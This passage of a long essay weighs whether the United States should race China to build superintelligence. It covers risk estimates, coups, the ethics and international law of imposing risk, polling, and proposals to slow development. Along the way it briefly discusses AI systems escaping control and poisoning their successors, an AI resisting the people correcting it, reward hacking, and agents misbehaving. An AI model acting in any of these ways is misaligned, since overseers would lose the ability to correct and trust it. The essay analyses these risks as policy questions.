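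At that pace, a five-month lead would equal more than four years of progress at today's speed, so it could easily be decisive. But a three-month safety study would mean giving up two and a half years of progress, which few governments would want to do. Chan and colleagues add that AI might speed up safety research as well, and that a shortage of chips for experiments might prevent the acceleration altogether. Without the acceleration, control would be easier, but a short lead would matter less.

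Amodei thinks a small lead may keep growing. If so, the leader could also gain a decisive advantage gradually, with time to keep its AI under control. Katzke and Futerman consider this unlikely because the losing side would see the result coming and could intervene early, and because gradual advances tend to spread across borders. Leaks have kept Chinese developers close behind, which supports the second point, though better security and tighter chip controls would weaken it.

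The critique shows that two probabilities rise together, but not by how much. Someone could accept every step and still put the risk of losing control at 20%. The critique therefore supports the weak claim, and it rules out combining the highest estimate of what superintelligence could do for its owner with the lowest estimate of the danger.

### Three barriers

Katzke and Futerman describe three barriers to winning. A country would have to avoid a war with rivals who might attack before it finished building superintelligence, then keep control of the superintelligence, and then stop the people in charge of it from taking over the country.

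A country can have good odds of avoiding each danger but much worse odds of avoiding them all. Suppose it has a 90% chance of avoiding war, an 85% chance of keeping control of its AI and a 70% chance of remaining a democracy. Its chance of doing all three would be only 54%. If it also had only an 80% chance of finishing first, its chance of the victory that advocates of racing want would be 43%. Slowing down would not remove these dangers, so the important question is how much racing increases them.

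Something that reduces one risk can increase another. Secrecy might make an attack less likely by hiding the project from China, but fewer outsiders would be able to find faults in the AI or notice a plot. Rendall and colleagues suggest that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against a misaligned one.

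### Amodei's two warnings

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* drew similar criticism when it appeared in September 2026. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control, then treating the same systems as obedient tools of ordinary states when he discusses China. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

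Amodei's position is more consistent than this suggests. In the passage Bauschard quotes, he considers both the possibility that China's AI projects lose control of their AI and the possibility that they keep control and dominate democracies militarily. He also wants American companies to slow down, though by no more than their lead. He had already written, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*, that building AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

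The passage is weaker on American companies. Amodei expects Chinese projects to "run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", but he concedes in the same essay that American companies, including Anthropic, have already had alignment failures. American companies may well be more careful than Chinese ones, but they have not prevented the risk, which makes an American lead worth less.

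In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei warns of a race to the bottom while his own company is winning it. That doesn't make his warning wrong, and the same is true of other companies' warnings about China.

### What a winner could still gain

The simplest reply to the strong claim is that alignment might succeed. Even if each side had an 80% risk of misalignment, winning would still be worth 0.14 in the earlier calculation. That is a reason to care who wins, but it doesn't justify hurrying. At the same 80% risk, a reduction in risk of less than one percentage point would be enough to justify the three-month wait discussed earlier.

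A lead can also matter without superintelligence. Bauschard imagines China having AI that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways American systems could not detect or counter. He grants that democracies need enough AI to prevent this. Anthropic says that countries that lead in AI can shape the rules for everyone else. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* distinguishes the race to invent AGI from the contest to use AI well, and suggests that the second may matter more.

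These are good reasons to want strong cyber defences, widespread use of AI and influence over standards. None of them requires a country to be first to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to it. Tegmark similarly wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with AI that people can control and to hold back AGI until developers can prove it is safe. He points out that regulators expect a jet engine to fail less than once in a million hours.

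The most ambitious reply is Aschenbrenner's hope that the leader could impose safety rules on everyone else. If the first builder could stop the second in the earlier example, where two countries each run a 20% risk, the overall risk would stay at 20% instead of rising to 36%. So even someone who fears only misalignment has a reason to want the most careful developer to finish first.

But the first builder could do this only if its own AI was aligned, so the plan doesn't help if the first attempt at alignment fails. Rendall and colleagues also doubt the rest of the plan. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either intimidate China into accepting American rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care about safety after winning, and they think the Trump administration has shown little concern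 for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

Alignment might also fail only in part. A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong post about Amodei's January essay, distinguishes three AIs in the *AI 2027* scenario: one mostly aligned, its successor misaligned but not hostile to its makers, and the next working against them. A country could get real benefits from either of the first two. OpenAI's agents misbehaved in 2026 without doing much damage, so a developer can survive a failure and learn from it.

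Partial failure is less reassuring when AI builds its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned AI could "poison" the development of the next one. In *AI 2027*, the mild failure comes just before the serious one. At the mild stage, it would be too early for a country to celebrate its lead, although it would still have time to stop development.

### Whether a winning democracy would stay one

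Even if the United States builds superintelligence first, avoids war and aligns its AI, the developers may not intend what the public wants. Katzke and Futerman point out that the few people in charge of the AI would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over China, whether they worked at a company, a government project or a security agency. Successful alignment would make a coup easier, because plotters could not rely on an AI with its own goals.

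*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the fastest route to power a "snap coup", in which whoever controls a superintelligence subverts every political and military authority. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe other routes. Sitting leaders could use an automated army to stage a "self-coup", or staff at the companies that built the army could turn it on the government. A company could also take power more slowly, by filing patents on an unprecedented scale or using a temporary lead to shape regulation in its favour.

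But concentrated power does not always end in tyranny. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available remedies fail. The United States has courts, elections and a free press, and its soldiers can refuse illegal orders.

AI could weaken each of these. Voters restrain a government by threatening to remove it, but *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that those in power can also restrict what voters can do, and that AI gives them an advantage. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else. AI could help a plotter persuade key officials, and a ruler who had automated the state would need the cooperation of fewer people. Elections might also come too late, since at ten times today's pace, AI would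 make 20 years' worth of progress between congressional elections.

Democracy would be safer if several companies and branches of government had AI of similar strength, or if progress were slow enough for courts and legislatures to keep up. But these conditions would also make it hard for the United States to gain a decisive advantage over China, so racing would achieve least when American democracy is best protected.

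Developers might instead build an AI that refuses to help with a coup. Katzke and Futerman think it would have to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as a good soldier does. But such an AI would be harder to correct. If it misunderstood those principles, it might resist the people trying to fix it, and developers trying to prevent tyranny could lose control of the AI. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that any limits could constrain such a powerful system, in which case the best available outcome might be "enlightened despotism".

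An American victory would still differ from a Chinese one. Power in China is already concentrated in one party, whereas anyone trying to seize power in the United States would first have to defeat institutions that might withstand the attempt. But the United States could win the race and then cease to be a democracy, so the chance that a democracy wins should not be treated as the chance that democracy survives.

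Suppose a winning democracy has a 70% chance of remaining one and otherwise becomes a dictatorship no better than China's. In the earlier example, where authoritarian control was half as bad as loss of control and racing raised the chance of winning from 60% to 80%, racing would break even at a misalignment risk of 18% instead of 20%. Katzke and Futerman expect racing itself to endanger democracy, because a racing country would build its AI quickly, in secret and without public input. If racing cut the chance of remaining a democracy from 70% to 50%, it would break even at just under 9%, so it would be the worse choice even if it added nothing to the 10% misalignment risk that came with slowing down.

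## Whether one state may impose the risk on everyone

Racing to superintelligence could be a good bet for the United States but a bad one for most of the people it would endanger. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government thinks China building superintelligence would be as disastrous as losing control of its own, even if China could control it. The government therefore builds superintelligence because it prefers a 10% chance of losing control to a 20% chance that China builds it.

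Someone judging for humanity as a whole would also count the risk of extinction in the cases where China builds the AI. If China would lose control one time in ten, just as the United States would, then holding back carries a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of Chinese dominance. By building, the United States would raise the chance of extinction from 2% to 10% to remove the 18% chance of Chinese dominance.

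If Chinese dominance is a fraction *d* as bad as extinction, holding back is as bad as an extinction risk of 2% + 18% × *d*. Building carries a 10% risk, so the two options are equally bad when *d* is about 0.44.

| Chinese dominance compared with extinction | Holding back is as bad as an extinction risk of | Extinction risk from building | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as bad | 20% | 10% | Build |
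| 44% as bad | 10% | 10% | Equal |
| A third as bad | 8% | 10% | Hold back |
| A tenth as bad | 3.8% | 10% | Hold back |

Anyone who shares Compton's view of extinction belongs near the bottom of the table. Many people in third countries may belong there too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state with a decisive advantage could replace today's system, in which no authority stands above states, with a hierarchy. Someone in Taiwan might care enormously which country is at the top, while someone in Brazil or Nigeria might expect to live under a foreign superpower either way and see Chinese dominance as only somewhat worse than American dominance.

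People outside the United States and China would bear most of the loss. They make up nearly four fifths of the world's population, while Americans make up about 4%. A 10% chance of human extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, more than 600 million of them outside those two countries.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government's desire to survive may not protect everyone else, because the government may accept a threat to humankind to avoid a likelier one to itself alone. They agree with the political scientist Nathan Sears, whom they quote, that a threat to humankind threatens every nation's survival. But in their example, a government that understands this danger and wants to survive still builds advanced AI.

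### What the ethics of risk allows

People put one another at risk all the time, for example by driving or by flying aircraft over houses. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small the chance of a harm must be before imposing it stops violating anyone's rights. A right against every risk would forbid most of ordinary life, so philosophers have looked for conditions that make a risk acceptable.

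The most obvious objection is the lack of consent. A patient may accept a 10% chance of dying in surgery, but a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, however good the odds. No government has asked the world's people whether they accept the risk from superintelligence, and children and future generations could not answer. But requiring everyone's consent would give each of eight billion people a veto. It would also rule out American restraint, because nobody in Taiwan has consented to the 18% chance of Chinese dominance that comes with it. The lack of consent is a good reason to seek agreement, but it doesn't settle which risk to run if agreement fails.

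The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding test in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He presumes that nobody may expose another person to risk, but allows an exception if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone gains from having roads.

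Superintelligence might pass this test too if everyone shared the benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and someone in Nigeria with an incurable cancer might gladly accept some risk for that. But only the benefits that racing adds are relevant. If careful development would produce the same cures a year later, racing only brings them a year sooner, which matters a great deal to those who would die in that year and little to most others. The main benefit that advocates claim for racing is security, which would go mostly to Americans and their allies. The risks are not reciprocal either, since Nigeria cannot expose Americans to anything comparable.

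A government that feels threatened would more naturally appeal to self-defence. But Judith Jarvis Thomson argues in *Self-Defense* (1991) that people may kill an attacker to save their own lives but may not kill a bystander. If China is the attacker, people in third countries are bystanders.

Advocates can reply that the United States would not intend to harm anyone. The ethics of war allows an army to endanger civilians as a side effect if the expected harm is proportionate to the goal and no less harmful means would do. Both conditions are hard to meet here. The expected deaths are roughly ten times the number killed in the Second World War, and chip controls, better security and a nuclear deterrent are less harmful ways for a country to defend itself. Self-defence also normally requires an attack that is under way or imminent, and a Chinese developer several months behind is not attacking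 anyone.

Nozick imagined an aggressor who straps innocent people to the front of a tank, so that nobody can stop the tank without hitting them. He asked whether, if the defender may fire, the people on the tank may shoot back. If an American government claimed self-defence as a reason to endanger India, it would have trouble explaining why India could not sabotage American data centres in self-defence.

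Racing might still be justified as the lesser evil. In Joel Feinberg's 1978 example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to survive. The hiker is justified in violating the owner's rights but owes compensation afterwards. The standard is higher when the victims would lose their lives. Jeff McMahan's *Killing in War* (2009) treats such harm as justified only if it prevents substantially more harm than it causes.

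This is the most promising argument for racing, because it depends on the facts. If racing carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction and holding back carried a 50% chance of permanent, cruel tyranny over the whole world, most people would probably call racing the lesser evil. With the figures in Katzke and Futerman's example, racing prevents only twice as much harm as it causes, even if Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction. If dominance is a third as bad, racing causes more harm than it prevents. Unlike the hiker, a government that caused extinction could not compensate anyone.

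### Whether the United States is entitled to decide

Advocates could argue that the United States would be protecting other countries as well as itself. Amodei writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", and a world under Chinese control would be bad for many people besides Americans. But a rescuer may act without consent only when the person in danger cannot give it, and other governments can. Japan and Taiwan might well agree, but others might not, since people in many countries now view China more favourably than the United States, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). A country that claims to take a risk on others' behalf should at least find out whether they want it to.

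Another argument for imposing the risk is that China would do so anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. Williams thought that this could not settle whether George should take the job, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do.

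Someone who judges actions only by their results can reject Williams's view and still think the argument needs a lot of evidence. In Katzke and Futerman's example, China has only a one-in-five chance of building advanced AI, so eight of the ten percentage points of extinction risk from an American project would be new. If China were certain to build it and just as likely to lose control, an American project would avoid adding risk only if it stopped the Chinese one. If both projects went ahead, the combined risk would be about 19%.

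Beijing could make the same argument. A Chinese official who considered American dominance as bad as extinction, and who saw a one-in-five chance that the United States would build superintelligence, would also decide to race. Each government would then use the other's plans as an excuse for its own. Chinese state media have taken the opposite position. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) argues that countries with advanced AI have a greater obligation to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. The editorial is weak evidence of what the government would do, but other countries can quote it if China races.

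American advocates can answer that the two governments are not equally entitled to decide, because Americans elect theirs. That helps justify the risk to Americans, who can remove a president who takes too much risk, provided they survive the results. It does much less to justify the risk to everyone else, just as being elected by Americans doesn't entitle a government to tax or conscript Nigerians.

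*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, a 2007 paper by the political theorist Robert Goodin, argues that if everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, almost everyone would need a vote on almost everything. Few people accept that conclusion. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates that affect Mexico, for example, and Mexicans have no vote. But Mexico can adjust to higher interest rates or recover from a recession, and no country could adjust to or recover from losing control of a superintelligence. One can reject a worldwide vote on interest rates and still think that a decision to risk that irreversible loss of control needs more than one country's approval.

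If the US government raced to build superintelligence in secret, it would be doubtful that even Americans had consented to the risk, since elections give voters little control over a project they don't know about. Katzke and Futerman think this would undermine the country's authority to build it at all.

### What international law requires

International law deals with countries that endanger their neighbours. In 1941, the tribunal in the *Trail Smelter* case held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged crops and forests in Washington State. In 2001, the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts and clarifies international law, adopted more detailed articles, under which a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across its borders, or at least to minimise the risk. The articles explicitly cover a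 low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many experts would describe the danger from advanced AI. The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has recognised the basic duty as binding on all states.

The standard is *due diligence*. Whether a state has met it depends on whether the state took reasonable precautions, not on whether harm followed. More dangerous activities require more care. The duty also requires a state to regulate dangerous activities by anyone on its territory, including private companies.

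An American government that followed the commission's articles would require developers to get permission before building a superintelligence and would assess the danger to other countries. It would then notify those countries, share what it knew and consult them about preventive measures. This would give them more information and more of a hearing than they have now, but not a veto. If the talks failed, the United States could go ahead as long as it took their interests into account.

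It is uncertain whether the articles apply to AI. They cover harm through "physical consequences", a phrase the commission chose partly to exclude the effects of economic policy. Harm from a pathogen designed by an AI would probably count. It is less clear whether the articles would cover a gradual loss of political control or code that spreads through foreign computers.

A second problem is that people disagree about the size of the risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle solves this problem. Under this principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, combine it with the human right to life, and conclude that states have a positive duty to regulate AI that might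 cause extinction.

The argument suits the danger, since nobody can wait for conclusive evidence of extinction. But Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires. The principle could also support racing, because an advocate of racing would call permanent Chinese dominance an irreversible harm that demands early action. The right to life is also too narrow for their argument. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that a state must respect the right to life of people abroad whom its activities affect directly and foreseeably. But the United States has long denied that the treaty the Committee oversees binds it outside its territory, and China has never ratified it.

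In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but could not decide whether this held when a state's survival was at stake. A government that feared Chinese dominance would surely claim to be in that position. But the law on "necessity" sometimes excuses a state for breaking an obligation, though not if its action would seriously impair an essential interest of the international community, and human survival is plainly such an interest.

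Existing AI rules don't settle whether one state may impose this risk on everyone. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but as Druzin and colleagues point out, it does not specifically address extinction. It also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security, and a government racing to build superintelligence would describe its work that way.

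Enforcement is weak even when a country has a good case. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. The International Court of Justice told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case was pending, but France continued testing. The court closed the case in 1974, after France announced that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, without deciding whether the tests were lawful. A country worried about American or Chinese AI would be even less likely to get a hearing, because neither power accepts the court's general authority to decide cases against it.

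### What the public wants

The United States government could claim more authority to race if Americans wanted it to, but most seem to want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 American adults surveyed in late September thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten respondents thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

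People could hold both views without having considered how they conflict, so polls that force a choice are more informative. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even when the question warned that the United States might lose its lead to China. In another Change Research survey a year earlier, a majority had also wanted to maintain the American lead and slow China's progress.

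Support is weaker for stronger measures. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development. The figure was 58% among Kamala Harris voters and 44% among Trump voters. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) adds that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but that respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind.

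Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave respondents four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Independent safety standards had 86% support, even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI but not to stop it. Quinnipiac also asked which worried respondents more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. That result helps the China hawks, but "people" could mean terrorists, companies or the respondents' own government as easily as the Chinese Communist Party.

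Many Americans want their country to lead in AI. In Pew's survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Older people cared more: 56% of those aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* also concludes that the public cares strongly about staying ahead of China.

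Many respondents were wrong about who is ahead, however. In the Pew survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12% thought the United States was, although the best models have been American throughout the race. Someone who believes the United States is behind may see a delay as surrender, when it would reduce an existing lead. Support for slowing down might be higher if more people knew the United States was ahead.

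A survey on superintelligence by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of American adults favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe. When asked who should decide about its development, respondents chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ahead of AI companies. The institute campaigns against superintelligence and wrote the questions, but the later polls by news organisations and universities had broadly similar results.

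According to Stanford figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 85% of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, two of China's most prestigious institutions. About 80% expected AI to do more good than harm. But 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, while 26% expected it to be safe regardless of the level of cooperation. These students are a small elite, and they answered before most of the events that have alarmed Americans.

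There is much less evidence about people in third countries, who have the strongest complaint. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. The United States' lead over China is modest, and it does not show that people want American protection.

Poll results like these don't give anyone the authority to risk extinction, and the questions quoted here don't specify how large the risk is. Someone who wants AI to develop "more slowly" might accept a 1% chance of disaster or refuse a one-in-a-million chance. But the results make it hard for an American government to claim that the public has asked it to race.

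### What would make a decision more legitimate

A government that decided to race could do much to strengthen its claim to act for others, starting with publishing its estimate of the danger, including how much of that danger comes from racing. Outsiders would need a way to check the estimate, and Amodei has proposed giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to AI companies. Some details would help rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's evidence. But a government can disclose, for example, that it expects a 10% chance of losing control without explaining how to train the model.

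The state could also ask its legislature to vote. Congress has the power to declare war, and a project with a 10% chance of killing everyone is at least as serious. A vote would matter most if it came before the final stage of development and set a limit on acceptable risk. If legislators voted only after a company had built the model, they would face great pressure to approve it. Their approval would also mean little if all their information came from that company. Amodei himself argues that society "must have a say" in how AI is used, and that slower development would leave more time for public debate.

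Neither step would give foreigners a voice. Giving each state a veto would be unworkable, and China could use its veto to stop American development while continuing its own. Consultation is more realistic. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. The United States could present its risk estimates there and respond publicly to objections. It could also let countries outside its alliances nominate some of the evaluators. These measures would require less agreement than the treaties now under discussion, and the United States could adopt them without waiting for China.

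Some third countries could demand a say in the decision. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan produces most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory they need. If these countries made their supplies conditional on safety standards, American companies would find the standards hard to ignore. Brazil and Nigeria have no such leverage and would depend on others to speak for them.

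Sharing the benefits would help racing pass Hansson's test, which requires that everyone exposed to the risk gain from it. A promise to share them would be more credible if the United States made it binding before it won the race. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 51% of Americans expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and only 7% expected it to narrow the gap. Amodei's coalition would share its benefits as a reward to countries that supported it, but Hansson's test would also require gains for people in countries that refused to join and for the 1.4 billion people in China.

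## Ways to loosen the trade

If the US government could build AI more carefully without losing its lead, it would have less risk to justify to everyone else. It could hold China back, which doesn't require China's agreement. It could make all American developers slow down at once, so that none gains on the others. Or it could persuade China to slow down too, which would protect people best but is hardest to arrange.

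### Holding the rival back

Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Export controls on chips lengthen the lead and also reduce how much ground China gains during each pause. In the earlier example, cutting China's speed by a third stretched a nine-month lead to 13.5 months, so a three-month pause would still leave 10.5 months instead of six.

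Controls reduce misalignment risk only if American developers spend some of the extra time on safety. The controls could also make Chinese AI more dangerous if developers there responded to a chip shortage by cutting safety experiments first.

Export controls fail when China gets the computing power anyway. Anthropic's Jack Clark (2025) told a House committee that their success would depend on whether the government could close loopholes. One loophole is that a Chinese company can rent chips in a foreign data centre and use them over the internet without importing anything. In September 2026 Amodei asked Washington to crack down on this and on smuggling, and to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He now backs the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Even well-enforced controls work slowly,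 because the chips China already has will run for years.

Better security against theft protects the lead and makes it harder for a misaligned model to escape. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Fixing that many is impressive, but it is worrying that a leading developer had so many weaknesses and that nobody knows how many are left.

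Security can't stop an employee from leaving with a good idea, or a rival from distilling a model that anyone can use. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block dangerous requests. The pause is meant to prevent misuse, but it also leaves Chinese developers with less to copy.

### Amodei's three steps and the waiting period

Holding China back does not stop American companies from racing one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps for slowing them down, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

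1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has begun working with evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but can't make anyone fix it.

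The second step, an agreement among competitors to slow down, may be illegal without the government's help because it can look like a cartel restricting its output. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, add that the companies haven't agreed on what to limit. The limit could apply to what models can do, how much compute goes into new ones, or how companies divide resources between building models and running them. Leicht thinks the danger would be almost as great as before if even one major developer refused to take part.

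A law would solve the problem of the company that refuses. In November, Amodei outlined one for companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would let the government block releases and internal training. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. A 90-day wait would give the developer in the opening example time for its three-month study, and its American competitors would have to wait too whenever they trained such a model.

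The wait would slow progress less than a complete stop because researchers could keep working with the older model. Suppose the new model would let them work one and a half times as fast. Work that would take 60 days with the new model would take 90 with the old one, so a 90-day wait would set them back 30 days, and a 60-day wait would set them back 20. A developer that produced three such models a year would lose two to three months a year. A country five to nine months ahead could keep its lead for a year or two at that rate.

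If the new model made research three times as fast, the annual loss would double to between four and six months. Waiting would then lose the most time when AI was improving itself fastest, which is also when a hidden fault could spread furthest. Tighter chip controls would matter more then because they could recover some of the lost time.

Anthropic's wait is only 14 days, during which its safety and security staff may still use the model. A developer could get around a legally required wait by exploiting its definitions. It might bring in a series of small upgrades, none "significantly more capable" than the last, or argue that fixing the software that runs its training does not count as improving the next model. Evaluators inside the company could catch some of this if the law gave them the power to object.

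### OpenAI's limits and Kaplan's objections

OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting capability itself. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to agree on a series of limits and to put safeguards in place before crossing each one. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had suggested *perplexity* as a measure a week earlier. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next small piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely options.

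Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on a private collection of its own code fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If the loss uses natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Small changes in either measure can therefore correspond to very large changes in ability, so a limit would have to be precise.

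An advantage of loss is that developers can measure it early, after training a model on large amounts of text but before using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results on tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in reply to Pachocki. He agrees that loss after the first stage helps to forecast how strong a model will be, but he objects to using loss alone as a limit.

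His main objection is that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If that index uses the same scale as Epoch AI's, the difference is about a year of frontier progress. A limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning can also encourage reward hacking.

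Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game the measure. Each company uses its own private code, so nobody can compare their figures. The companies could all use one test, but anyone who obtained it in advance could train on it. OpenAI's proposal names no outside body to check the results, whereas Kaplan wants embedded evaluators. Altman and Brockman have said that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is an encouraging precedent, but outsiders can't easily check it.

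Capability limits could use up far more of the lead than a 90-day wait would. A company would have to stay below each limit until its safeguards were ready, however long that took, while Chinese developers could keep catching up. If the safeguards took longer than the lead to build, the American companies would have to choose between breaking the limit and falling behind.

### Safety research with China

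Joint research could make Chinese AI safer without slowing American AI. In the formula used earlier, this research would lower the chance that an authoritarian state's AI is misaligned. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and a 15% risk of misalignment, and authoritarian control is worth 0.3. Cutting China's risk from 50% to 15% would then do as much good as cutting the American risk by about 2.6 percentage points.

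Sharing safety technology with a rival has a precedent in nuclear weapons. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described the electronic locks that prevented their unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. In AI, the best candidates for sharing are tests for deception, incident reports, and tools for checking compliance with an agreement. These would help a rival keep its AI under control without revealing much about how to build a stronger one.

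Other safety research is harder to share. Developers first used human feedback to make AI behave as people wanted, but it also made chatbots far more useful. An AI that reliably obeys its makers would also be a better tool for repression. Anyone who thinks Chinese rule would be worse than extinction should therefore oppose even successful joint research on alignment, though most people who fear Chinese dominance don't hold that view.

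### A verified halt

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposing a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead the treaty and be the first members of its governing council.

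The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor any run above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover training even that model. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone keeping more than 16 H100 chips together, or the equivalent, would have to put them in a monitored facility. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

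Most controversially, the ban would also cover research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the limit after about 15 months, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough to train dangerous AI.

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". They also accept that it would forgo some of AI's benefits, create some openings for authoritarian abuse and perhaps leak secrets. They think the treaty is still worth it because racing is riskier. Someone who thinks racing adds one or two percentage points of risk, and who fears permanent Chinese rule, would disagree. But China would not take the lead under the treaty, because neither country could train more capable AI. The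 United States would also still have more chips, which would give it a head start if the treaty collapsed.

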